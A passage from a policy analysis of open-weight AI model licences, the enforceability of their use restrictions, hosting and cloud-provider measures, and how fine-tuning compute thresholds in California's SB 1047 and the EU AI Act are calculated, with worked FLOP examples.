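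The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) reports that some licences forbid using a model or its outputs to develop a competing one. Terms can also differ within a model family. Alibaba released the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0 but limited the 3-billion version to non-commercial use. A derivative can inherit several sets of terms. Chae and colleagues note that DeepSeek's distilled models carry both the MIT licence and the terms of the models DeepSeek built them from. Anyone who merges models from several families has to work out whether they can meet all the terms at once.

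#### The move towards permissive licences

GLM-5.2 has the fewest conditions in the table, yet American government evaluators judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. DeepSeek has loosened its terms. Its early releases used a custom licence with use restrictions, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, whereas *RankLLM* (2026) lists the later V3-0324 under the MIT licence. *Open-Weight Licenses Are a Compliance Minefield Your Team Hasn't Mapped* (tianpan.co, 2026) classes DeepSeek V4, recent Qwen text models and Mistral Small as permissively licensed too.

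Competition may explain part of this. A derivative developer who dislikes one licence can start from another model of similar ability, so a base developer that adds demanding conditions may lose users without improving safety. In the sample from Chae and colleagues, 61.4% of models had permissive open-source licences and only 21.2% had a use policy mentioned in their documentation or licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) cites research finding that the share of models with use restrictions in their licences rose from almost zero to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. The two samples differ, but comparing them shows no sign of much growth since.

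Even the simplest conditions, such as preserving a copyright notice, often go unmet. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 models and other files that leading organisations had published under permissive labels, and only 7 (1.5%) included both the licence text and a copyright notice. A derivative developer can hardly preserve a notice that the base developer never supplied, so base developers who want others to pass on their terms could start by including both in their own releases.

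### Whether the terms bind anyone

A base developer's ability to enforce its requirements depends heavily on whether copyright protects the weights, because a contract generally binds only the people who accepted it, while copyright can bind anyone who copies a protected work.

Courts have protected software source code under copyright for decades, but whether copyright also protects model weights is unsettled. Chae and colleagues think protection is unlikely, because copyright requires a human author and an automated training process produces the weights. A developer could reply, correctly, that people chose the data, design and training goals, but deciding whether those choices make the weights a work of human authorship is much harder than deciding whether a programmer wrote some code.

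Whether copyright protects model weights affects how a base developer can enforce its licence conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US federal appeals court held that someone who broke the conditions of a free open-source software licence could be infringing copyright. If copyright protects weights, a base developer could make the same argument against a derivative developer who ignored its conditions. Otherwise, the base developer has to rely on contract law and show that the derivative developer agreed to the conditions.

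A page where users must click to accept the terms before downloading is good evidence of agreement, and much stronger than a link to a policy elsewhere. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), another appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that a retailer had merely linked to on its website. Chae and colleagues add that many model cards don't mention a use policy at all. Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen, for instance, appears in neither the model cards nor the licences.

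A use policy can also conflict with a permissive licence. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use and modify the work, sets out all the conditions for redistributing it, and does not require the recipient to accept anything. Chae and colleagues argue that a separate policy therefore cannot legally take some of those rights away. OpenAI published a short usage policy with gpt-oss, so the objection may apply there too. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the American government can run gpt-oss on isolated computers without any relationship with OpenAI. This independence is attractive to the user, but it leaves OpenAI with little influence.

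#### Someone who got the copy elsewhere

Suppose Ana clicks to accept a licence, downloads a model and uploads it to another site without the terms. Ben downloads Ana's copy and fine-tunes it for a use the licence prohibits. The base developer could sue Ana for breaking her contract if it could find her. Ben never made a contract with the developer, so it would need copyright or some other legal ground to sue him. Trade secret law is unlikely to help, since the developer made the weights public.

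This gap is the main reason to require distributors to pass on the licence terms. If Ana had made Ben accept the same licence, there would at least have been a contract with him. But the chain of contracts breaks as soon as one person ignores the requirement, and the findings from Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens early.

#### Remedies and past cases

A base developer might gain little by winning in court. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate for a loss, and a company that gives its weights away would struggle to prove a large one. A court could order a derivative developer to stop distributing a model, and an identifiable company would probably obey, but the order would not remove copies that others had already downloaded. Ending the licence is a serious threat only if the derivative developer needs it. If there is no copyright in the weights, a former licensee would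 be bound only by what it had agreed to do once the licence ended.

The cases that Chae and colleagues cite concern software and websites, not open-weight licences. The closest events involve takedown requests. After the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright complaints to sites that offered or linked to copies. Some sites complied, but no court decided whether Meta held copyright in the weights. A cautious host may therefore comply with a complaint even when the copyright is uncertain.

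The base developer also has to discover the breach before it can act, which is unlikely when the use is private. Licence terms are most useful against an identifiable company with lawyers and a public product, and least useful against the anonymous person most likely to strip out a model's safeguards for harmful purposes. This seriously limits any law that relies on licence terms.

### What hosting sites and cloud providers can add

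A hosting site such as Hugging Face has its own agreement with every account holder, so it can act whether or not copyright protects the weights. It can require uploaders to name the base model and licence, refuse incomplete uploads and remove models that break its rules. It can also gate a model, requiring people to accept the terms or apply for access before downloading. If Ana's upload had been gated, Ben would have been bound by its terms.

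When an uploader names a base model, the site could also automatically copy that model's restrictions and warnings to the derivative's page so that they aren't lost. Chae and colleagues suggest machine-readable records that follow a model through each round of fine-tuning, along with digitally signed model cards. These measures would probably help most with careless uploaders. A dishonest uploader could leave out the base model's name, and the site would then need to compare weights to identify the base model.

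Chae and colleagues propose that hosting sites respond to repeated, documented misuse by removing a model, restricting access to it or dropping it from search results. They also suggest giving well-documented models more prominence, which would reward good practice without a lawsuit. Sites can already remove models but seem to do so sparingly when a model lacks safeguards, since Hugging Face openly hosts thousands of models whose safeguards were removed by editing their weights. Removing a model would not stop other sites from hosting it, but it would make the model harder for casual users to get.

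Government-backed guidance in China gives model-hosting sites a larger role. Tse and colleagues report that the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has called on model providers and open-source communities to write shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell users what security responsibilities come with a downloaded model. Shared rules would at least give derivative developers fewer policies to read, and would make it harder for a model banned on one site to reappear on another.

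Cloud providers have more information, because they know who pays for the computers, and they can shut those computers off. They can also get users' clear agreement to licence terms. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry requires users to accept a model's licence before they use its serverless service, in which Microsoft manages the machines. A provider could refuse to offer derivatives that lack safeguards through such a service. It has much less control over customers who rent machines and load their own files, unless it inspects their private data, which many legitimate customers would reject.

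Checks based on the amount of computing have a different weakness. Under the version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed in August 2024, operators of large computing clusters would have had to record a customer's identity, payment details and business purpose. They would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's resources. These duties applied only when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The bill's main definition of such a model began above 10²⁶ operations, and the smallest cluster it covered could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would need

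10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds

or about 11.6 days. Researchers have removed a model's refusals with minutes of chip time. Customer checks of this kind would catch someone retraining a model on a huge scale, but not someone stripping out its safeguards.

American export rules may soon require broader checks. An interim rule that the Commerce Department posted on 16 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries, and requires providers to look beyond their immediate customers. The rule had not yet taken effect when the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) described it. It covers who may use advanced chips, not what they do to a model's safeguards, so it would help base developers only indirectly, by making it harder to fine-tune models anonymously at large scale on rented machines.

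### Requirements that shift liability

The final version of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, dropped the clause about reasonable requirements on derivative developers. It would instead have required base developers to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards of their own against critical harms from their models and their derivatives.

Section 22606(c)(1) voided any contract term that sought to waive a liability arising from a violation of the bill, make it harder to enforce, or shift it to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. The ban expressly covered contracts of adhesion, meaning standard terms that one side writes and the other can only accept or refuse. Almost every open-weight licence fits that description.

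For example, suppose a base developer released a model without taking reasonable care and someone used a derivative to cause a disaster. The base developer could not have relied on a licence clause that made the derivative developer pay its penalty. The penalty for some serious first violations could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if the computing cost $100 million. Few individual derivative developers could pay that, and their promise to pay would not protect victims or the state if they didn't have the money.

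Under the section, a base developer could still have required derivative developers to run tests, keep safeguards or name the base model, because none of these requirements would have shifted its own liability. It could probably have ended the licence of a derivative developer who refused. But if it had sued that developer to recover the penalty for its own violation, a court would probably have seen this as an attempt to shift liability.

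The distinction is useful even though the bill never became law. It gives a base developer a reason to choose requirements that actually reduce risk, because the developer remains liable for its own failures if the requirements don't work. Without the distinction, a base developer could write requirements that are impossible to meet and use any breach to shift liability to whoever broke them.

### The European open-source exemption

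The European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source general-purpose models from part of its rules, but a developer that adds use restrictions to its licence can lose this exemption. To qualify, according to the European Commission, the licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, without monetisation. The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model. Models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to threaten public safety or other major interests across the EU, do not qualify.

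Developers that qualify don't have to maintain technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems, or appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

Llama 4's licence seems a poor fit for these conditions, because it limits use by very large companies and withholds rights to some models from people in the EU. A short clause banning weapons development is a harder case, because it restricts use but only for purposes that are generally illegal anyway. The Commission's questions and answers contain no explicit exception for safety restrictions, so a developer that adds such restrictions takes some legal risk. The Commission also says that its guidelines are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the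 Act authoritatively.

Apache 2.0 and MIT avoid this uncertainty, which gives developers another reason to choose them. This incentive probably matters most to small organisations, for which the extra paperwork is a larger share of the work. It matters less for the most dangerous models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers of such models normally can't use the exemption whatever their licence says, so they lose nothing under this rule by adding use restrictions.

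A developer that wants to keep the exemption can offer safety guidance without making it a condition of the licence. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. A developer could release a model under the MIT licence and include a safety test, a guard model and a page explaining what fine-tuning tends to break. A company that accidentally weakened its model's refusals would then be much more likely to notice.

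## How to calculate fine-tuning compute, and what the base developer must disclose

A relative threshold is a share of the base model's training compute, so a derivative developer can't tell whether it has passed one without knowing how much compute the base model took. California's legislators addressed this on 5 June 2024, when they gave SB 1047 its first fine-tuning threshold, 25% of the original compute. That version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required base developers that released a covered model in a form others could fine-tune to give derivative developers enough information to determine "whether they have done a sufficient amount of fine tuning" to pass the threshold.

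The bill required the information before release but did not say what it had to contain. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi read this as a duty to state the training FLOP "so we can divide by four". That calculation works only if both developers count FLOP the same way, and the bill set no counting method.

The duty probably lasted about two weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 18 June, proposed a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead, and its summary of the amended bill does not mention the duty. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the next version of the bill to 20 June. The problem remains in Europe, where the Commission's guidelines also set the threshold as a share of the original compute, in this case one third.

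### What each kind of threshold requires

Let F be the compute used for fine-tuning and B the compute used to train the base model. A relative threshold is crossed when F/B is greater than a set share, and an absolute one when F is greater than a fixed number. The derivative developer can work out F from its own records, but only the base developer has the records for B.

An absolute threshold therefore needs much less disclosure, though it may still need some. The committee's fixed threshold applied only to someone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A derivative developer would have needed to know only whether the base model was covered.

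Even a relative threshold does not always require the exact value of B. If a base developer discloses only that it used at least 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold of one quarter must be at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so anyone who fine-tunes with less is below it. In California, derivative developers could have worked out this minimum just from knowing that the model was covered. A company that treats its training compute as a trade secret could publish a minimum, which would be enough for nearly everyone, and give the exact figure to the few who need it.

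### Counting from the model

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute from the number of parameters and the number of tokens. When a model processes a token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. This is the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to correct the weights. It calculates how the error depends on the values passed between layers (another 2 FLOP per parameter) and how it depends on the weights themselves (2 more). The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so

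C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models.

D is the total number of tokens the model trains on, including repeats. One model in the annex trained on 61 billion tokens of text 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. Fine-tuning data sets are often small enough that developers train on them several times. A derivative developer who enters only the size of the data set will then underestimate the compute.

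LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, needs about 4 FLOP per parameter per token. It saves nearly 2 of the 6 FLOP that full fine-tuning needs because it doesn't calculate corrections for the original weights. It can't skip the rest of the backward pass because the calculation has to pass back through the network to reach added weights in earlier layers, as Raschka explains in *Full finetuning vs LoRA cost*. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* puts LoRA at about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning, and erenovic (2025), in *Recap*, puts the saving at roughly 30%. Both summarise the same research, so they are not independent confirmation, but their figures are consistent with the 4 FLOP derived here.

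The compute saving from LoRA will rarely decide whether someone passes a threshold. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA has enough capacity to learn from a typical post-training data set but does worse in settings that resemble pre-training. A run large enough to approach a quarter of the original compute would usually resemble pre-training, so its developer would have good reason to update all the weights.

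Reinforcement learning takes additional compute because the model has to generate answers before the developer can score them. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter. Training all the weights on that token adds 6 FLOP per parameter, for a total of 8. Developers often generate several answers to each question and discard some, so they need to count generated tokens and training tokens separately.

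| Work done on each token | FLOP per parameter | Equivalent in fully trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Generating it | 2 | 1/3 |
| Training on it with LoRA | About 4 | About 2/3 |
| Training all the weights on it | 6 | 1 |
| Generating it, then training all the weights on it | 8 | 4/3 |

#### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so P should be the number of parameters the model uses for each token, called active parameters. This can be a small fraction of the total.

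The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Applying it unchanged to a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, would overstate the compute tenfold. This error would matter a great deal under an absolute threshold, but under a relative one it cancels out if both developers make it. It doesn't cancel out if the base developer counts only active parameters and the derivative developer counts all of them.

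#### Long documents

The formula also leaves out the compute used to compare each token with the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. The Commission treats this as negligible when the number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the model's input, a condition that practically every language model would meet. The footnote seems to contain an error, because the 2020 analysis of scaling laws that it cites uses the model's internal width (the number of values that represent each token inside the network) instead of the number of parameters.

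The difference can be large. For a model with a width of 16,384 and texts of 131,072 tokens, the omitted work adds roughly

131,072 / (12 × 16,384) ≈ 0.67

or two-thirds of the main figure. Someone who fine-tunes on whole books or large collections of code should add this work.

### A worked example

Take a hypothetical dense model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

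6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A derivative developer then updates all the weights using 100 million tokens, which is several hundred long books:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is two millionths of the original compute. Fine-tuning with LoRA on the same data would take about 1.6 × 10²⁰.

The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels:

F/B = (6 × P × D_fine-tuning) / (6 × P × D_base) = D_fine-tuning / D_base

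With full training of the same model, the share of compute is the ratio of tokens, here 100 million divided by 50 trillion. The derivative developer doesn't need to know the number of parameters, the type of chip or the base developer's FLOP figure. To exceed a 25% threshold, it would have to train on more than 12.5 trillion tokens, or 125,000 times as many as in the example.

For a project that mixes methods, the last column of the table above gives

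F/B ≈ (T_full + ⅔ T_LoRA + ⅓ T_generated) / D_base

where each T is the number of tokens handled in that way. Suppose a developer has the 400-billion-parameter model generate 10 billion tokens and trains all its weights on them. The numerator is about 13.3 billion and the share is 0.027%. If the base model also went through a lot of reinforcement learning, its pre-training tokens alone would understate the denominator. The derivative developer would then overestimate its own share, which is the safer mistake.

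The committee made a similar comparison with GPT-4. According to leaked specifications, which the committee warned might not be entirely reliable, the model was trained on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee converted to about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of the original training. Even if the leaked figure were wrong by a factor of ten, a run that noticeably changed the model would still use far less than a quarter of the original training.

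### Counting from the hardware

A developer can also start from the chips it used:

C = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran. Multiplying by 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum number of operations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip achieved on average. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

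The Commission illustrates the method with an image model whose model card reports 200,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. It assumes a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and utilisation of 50%:

200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 10²³ FLOP

The Commission rates the newer H100 chip at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At an assumed 40% utilisation, the 100-million-token fine-tune of the 400-billion-parameter example model takes about 170 chip-hours, so a machine with eight chips would finish it in less than a day. The original training takes about 84 million chip-hours, or 70 days on 50,000 chips.

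Chip-hours appear on the bill, but utilisation usually has to be measured, and a wrong guess can cause a large error. The Commission applies its assumption of 50% utilisation to a language model with a billion parameters and 370,000 H100 hours, and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the other formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model in the annex. Either the chips ran well below 50% utilisation or many of the hours went on something other than ordinary training, so the true figure could be several times lower.

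A chip's peak speed is roughly twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic has to use the chip's 8-bit speed. If it used the 16-bit speed with the same utilisation, it would report only about half the compute. SB 1047 also counted integer and floating-point operations alike.

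Some developers save memory by discarding values from the forward pass and recalculating them when the backward pass needs them. This can add about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The Commission says developers need not count this recomputation, so anyone using measured chip activity should subtract it. The method based on parameters and tokens already leaves it out.

Reinforcement learning makes the hardware method harder to apply because the model spends part of the chip time generating text. It does this one token at a time, which often leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. A developer that applied its training utilisation to the hours spent on generation would overstate the compute. Calculating generation and training hours separately, or counting tokens, would be more accurate.

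#### How accurate the figures need to be

The Commission lets developers choose any method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. This is reasonable for a single total but quite loose for a ratio. If the true fine-tuning compute is 30% above the derivative developer's estimate, and the true base compute is 30% below the published one, the true share is

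1.3 / 0.7 ≈ 1.86

times the calculated one. A developer that calculated 15% might really have used 28%, and so be over a 25% threshold without knowing it. Comparing token counts avoids most of this error. For ordinary fine-tuning the uncertainty makes no difference, since two millionths times 1.86 is still less than four millionths.

### What a base developer should disclose

The most useful disclosure is total training compute, with the method used to count it. For the 400-billion-parameter model, the developer could write, "1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, calculated as 6 × 400 billion parameters × 50 trillion tokens, excluding failed runs and data generation." Without the method, derivative developers wouldn't know whether to exclude the same things from their own count.

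Both developers' figures depend on the number of active parameters. Derivative developers can often work this number out from the configuration published with the weights, but the base developer can state it in one line and prevent the tenfold error described above. If the base developer also discloses the number of training tokens, including repeats, anyone who fine-tunes all the weights can calculate their share by dividing their own token count by that number. A base developer that calculated compute from hardware use should give the chip type, chip-hours, precision and utilisation so that others can repeat the calculation.

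The developer should also say how much fine-tuning it did before release. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, notes that an open model may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning. The bill's June version excluded a model from the definition of a derivative if it "is fine-tuned" with more than 25% of the original compute, without saying who had to do the fine-tuning. If a base developer had used 20% before release, someone who added 6% might have wondered whether the total of 26% made them responsible. A separate figure for fine-tuning before release would have shown them which part was their own.

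It would also help to identify which model is the "original". A company may build a new release by further training one of its earlier models. Anyone who fine-tunes that release needs to know whether the published compute total includes the earlier model's training, since leaving it out could make the denominator far too small.

A base developer may have reasons to report a low compute figure. Under a relative threshold, a lower total makes derivative developers responsible after less fine-tuning. It can also keep the base model itself below the threshold for stricter duties, such as 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047 or 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU. Asking for the counting method, parameters and tokens together is an easy safeguard, because a false total would have to be consistent with all three.

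#### What European law makes available

The EU's AI Act does not require base developers to tell derivative developers how much compute went into the base model. According to the European Commission, the technical documentation that developers keep for the authorities must cover computational resources. For the separate documentation meant for companies that build the model into their own systems, the Commission lists items such as intended tasks, architecture, parameters and training data, but not compute. Developers that qualify for the open-source exemption don't have to prepare either document.

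The person who has to divide by this figure therefore can't see it, even if a regulator has it on file. The Commission anticipated this and set fixed fallback thresholds. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that they apply when a downstream modifier, the Commission's term for someone who modifies another company's model, can't be expected to know or estimate the original compute.

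### What model cards give, and how outsiders estimate the rest

Model cards often contain some of these figures but seldom all of them. Meta's 2025 card for Llama 4, one of the fuller ones, lists 17 billion active parameters out of 400 billion, about 22 trillion training tokens and 2.38 million hours on H100 chips for the Maverick version. It does not include a total in FLOP, but readers can calculate one from the active parameters and tokens, calculate another from the chip hours, and compare the two.

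The calculation from active parameters and tokens gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The calculation from hardware, using the 16-bit speed and the Commission's 50% utilisation, gives 4.2 × 10²⁴, almost twice as much. The two estimates agree if utilisation was about 26%, which is plausible for a mixture of experts because its chips have to exchange a lot of data. The comparison also confirms that active parameters are the right ones to count, because using all 400 billion gives 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times what those chips could have done in that time at full speed.

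OpenAI's 2025 model card for gpt-oss-120b reports 2.1 million H100 hours and 5.1 billion active parameters, but gives the size of the training data only as trillions of tokens, so a derivative developer can't calculate the ratio of tokens. At utilisation between 25% and 50%, the hours correspond to between 1.9 × 10²⁴ and 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A quarter of the lower figure, about 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP, is a safe limit for anyone who accepts that range of utilisation.

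When a model card gives neither hours nor tokens, outsiders have to infer compute from the size of the developer's computing cluster, the length of the training run, its reported cost, or similar models whose compute is known. Any of these estimates can be wrong by a large factor. In 2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. For over a third of the candidates, then, it was uncertain whether they exceeded 10²³ FLOP.

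These estimates are good enough for small projects. If Epoch AI had overestimated a base model's compute tenfold, a developer who thought it had used two millionths of the original compute would really have used 20 millionths, still a tiny share. A company planning to use 20% of the original compute would need the base developer's own figure, and would probably be large enough to ask for it.

### Failed runs and repeated attempts

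The European Commission tells developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. They may leave out compute that helps only through lessons people learn from it, such as exploratory research. The Commission doesn't mention failed training runs by name, but this principle suggests leaving out an abandoned run whose weights nobody used again. When a run crashes and developers restart it from the last saved copy of the weights, they should probably also leave out the compute used between that copy and the crash, since none of that work survives in the final model.

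Chip-hours taken from a bill include these losses unless the developer subtracts them, while a count based on the tokens the final model trained on excludes them. If a base developer calculated compute from its bill and a derivative developer calculated it from tokens, the derivative developer's share would look too small.

The guidelines don't settle how much compute to count when a derivative developer fine-tunes the same model twenty times and publishes only the best result. The principle about lessons learned suggests counting one run. But the Commission is stricter about generated data. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10. The same argument would seem to apply to the fine-tuning runs, so a developer near the threshold would be wise to count all twenty.

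### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Producing it can take more compute than training on it. Suppose a derivative developer has the 400-billion-parameter model write a billion tokens, keeps the best 100 million and trains on those. Generation takes

2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

and training takes 2.4 × 10²⁰. Counting only the training would miss more than three-quarters of the total.

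Whether the developer has to count the compute used for generating training data depends on which of the Commission's two definitions applies. For models with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, developers count cumulative compute, which includes compute used to generate data that isn't publicly accessible. For other models, they count only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. Generating a training set in advance seems to fall outside this second definition. Reinforcement learning is less clear, because the model generates its answers as part of the same process that updates it. A base developer should say which definition its total follows.

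Compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count if the data is publicly accessible. The Commission's reason is that such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. This exemption is practical, but a developer could leave a large amount of compute out of its total by publishing its data set.

A developer that trains a student model by distillation doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher. Counting it would be hard, since the teacher may be a closed model whose training compute was never disclosed. But if the student's developer keeps the teacher's outputs private, it should count the compute used to generate them towards cumulative compute. With a closed teacher, it would have to guess that amount, because it doesn't know how many active parameters the teacher has. A small student can also gain a great deal from a strong teacher while its own compute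 stays low, so the count may be a poor measure of how much more capable the student has become.

The Commission also excludes the compute used to train the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning, so a developer should leave it out of both sides of the ratio.

### Merged models

Averaging the weights of two 400-billion-parameter models takes around a trillion operations, far less than training either model on a single page of text. But the merged model contains the results of both models' training, so the Commission adds the training compute of the two original models to the merged model's cumulative total.

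It doesn't say what to do when the parents share a base model. Suppose Ana and Ben each fine-tune the 400-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, and Carla merges their versions. Adding the two parents' totals gives about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which counts the original training twice. It would make more sense to count the shared training once, for a total of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP plus the two small fine-tunes. Otherwise, people could raise a model's official total indefinitely by merging near-identical copies.

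SB 1047 defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by training it with new data. Carla used no data, so her own fine-tuning compute is zero under that definition, even if the merged model can do things neither parent could. The definition also has a small gap, since it doesn't cover further training on a model's original data. thezvi wanted the bill to state that additional training in the style of pre-training counted as fine-tuning.

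### Successive fine-tunes by different people

Suppose three companies improve the 400-billion-parameter model one after another, each using 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 15% of the original compute. The final model has had 45% more training compute than the original, but no company has passed 25% on its own.

Lawmakers could add the fine-tunes together, but this would be unfair to some people. If the first two companies had used 24.9999% between them, a hobbyist who added 100 million tokens of recipes would cross the threshold and become responsible for a model that others had changed far more. The hobbyist might also have no way of knowing they had crossed it, since developers of derivative models often fail to pass on even a licence.

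In August 2024, the bill's author amended it so that only a person's own fine-tuning counted. Calvin says that common law would stop people from coordinating their runs to evade the threshold. That seems likely to work against a company that splits one project among its subsidiaries, because there would be contracts and messages to use as evidence. It would not apply to three unconnected companies that each built on the last one's work in good faith, because they would not have coordinated.

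The choice of denominator also affects the result. The third company could compare its 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the original model, which gives 15%, or with the version it downloaded, which had taken 1.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP and gives 11.5%. If each developer uses the version it downloaded, the permitted amount grows at every step. With a 25% limit, the first company could use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the second 3.75 × 10²⁵. Measuring everyone against the first base model would keep the limit constant, but derivative developers could do that only if the base model's compute figure were passed on with the weights. The simplest way to pass it on is for each model card to repeat the original figure and add a line for every later fine-tune, with the amount of compute and who used it.

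## Fine-tuning thresholds in American bills and laws

California's SB 1047 had no fine-tuning threshold in April 2024. Legislators changed how the bill treated fine-tuning three times before passing it in August. Under the final version, someone who fine-tuned an existing model would have taken on a developer's duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the law California enacted a year later counts fine-tuning differently.

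| Version | Fine-tuning needed before a model stopped being a derivative | Problem the change addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2024 | No amount was enough | Starting point |
| 5 June 2024 | More than 25% of the original compute | Base developers answered for later training of any size |
| Late June 2024 | 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The June text did not clearly make anyone responsible above 25% |
| August 2024 | 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million | A regulator could later have lowered the compute figure and caught small developers |

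### April: every modified copy was a derivative

The California Legislature's April text classified every copy of a model as a derivative, no matter how much further training it had received. It excluded only models trained entirely independently.

A company could have downloaded the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model, which took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and trained it further with ten times that compute. The result would still have been a derivative, even though the company had supplied 91% of the total compute. The base developer would have had to guard against harm from that derivative before releasing the base model, without knowing that the company existed. The blogger thezvi, who broadly supported the bill, thought this could have made anyone who released open weights fully liable for unrelated models that others trained on top of theirs.

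The same definition could have exempted the second company from most of the duties, which applied only to models that were not derivatives. Because the definition covered derivatives of any AI model, large or small, a developer could have trained a small, old model past 10²⁶ operations and argued that the result was a derivative. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later pointed out that a developer could, even more simply, copy its own model to different hardware and claim the exemption for the copy.

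### June: a quarter of the original compute

The 25% rule, which the California Legislature added on 5 June, removed more heavily fine-tuned models from this definition. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, made that week's amendments in response to industry objections. Some critics also worried that the bill would reach smaller developers, so he limited covered models to those whose training compute cost more than $100 million.

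thezvi defended the 25% rule on the ground that a base developer whose model had received less fine-tuning than that "did most of the work" and should bear the consequences. That is a good reason to have a threshold, but it doesn't lead to 25%. A base developer still accounts for 79% of the total compute when someone else adds slightly more than a quarter, and for half of it when someone else adds as much again. thezvi accepted that the figure was open to negotiation.

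The amendment defined when a model stopped being a derivative, but did not specify that the model then became a covered model with a responsible developer of its own. A covered model needed more than 10²⁶ operations of training, and the text did not specify whether the original training counted toward a fine-tuned model's total. If a company fine-tuned the 400-billion-parameter model with 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, its own training fell well short of the threshold, but the total including the original training was 1.5 × 10²⁶. If only the company's own compute counted, no developer would have been responsible for the model once it stopped being a derivative.

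### Late June: a fixed number of operations

The committee's amendments, prepared for a hearing on 18 June, closed this gap. They added a second kind of covered model, made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. According to the committee, responsibility would pass to whoever did the fine-tuning. Below that amount, a fine-tuned copy remained a derivative and the base developer was still responsible. The law firms Orrick (2024) and Foley & Lardner (2024) described the fixed figure as part of the bill in July.

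The two rules set the same threshold for the 400-billion-parameter model, since a quarter of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is 3 × 10²⁵, but they set different thresholds for other models.

| Compute used for the base model | 25% of it | 3 × 10²⁵ as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 30% |
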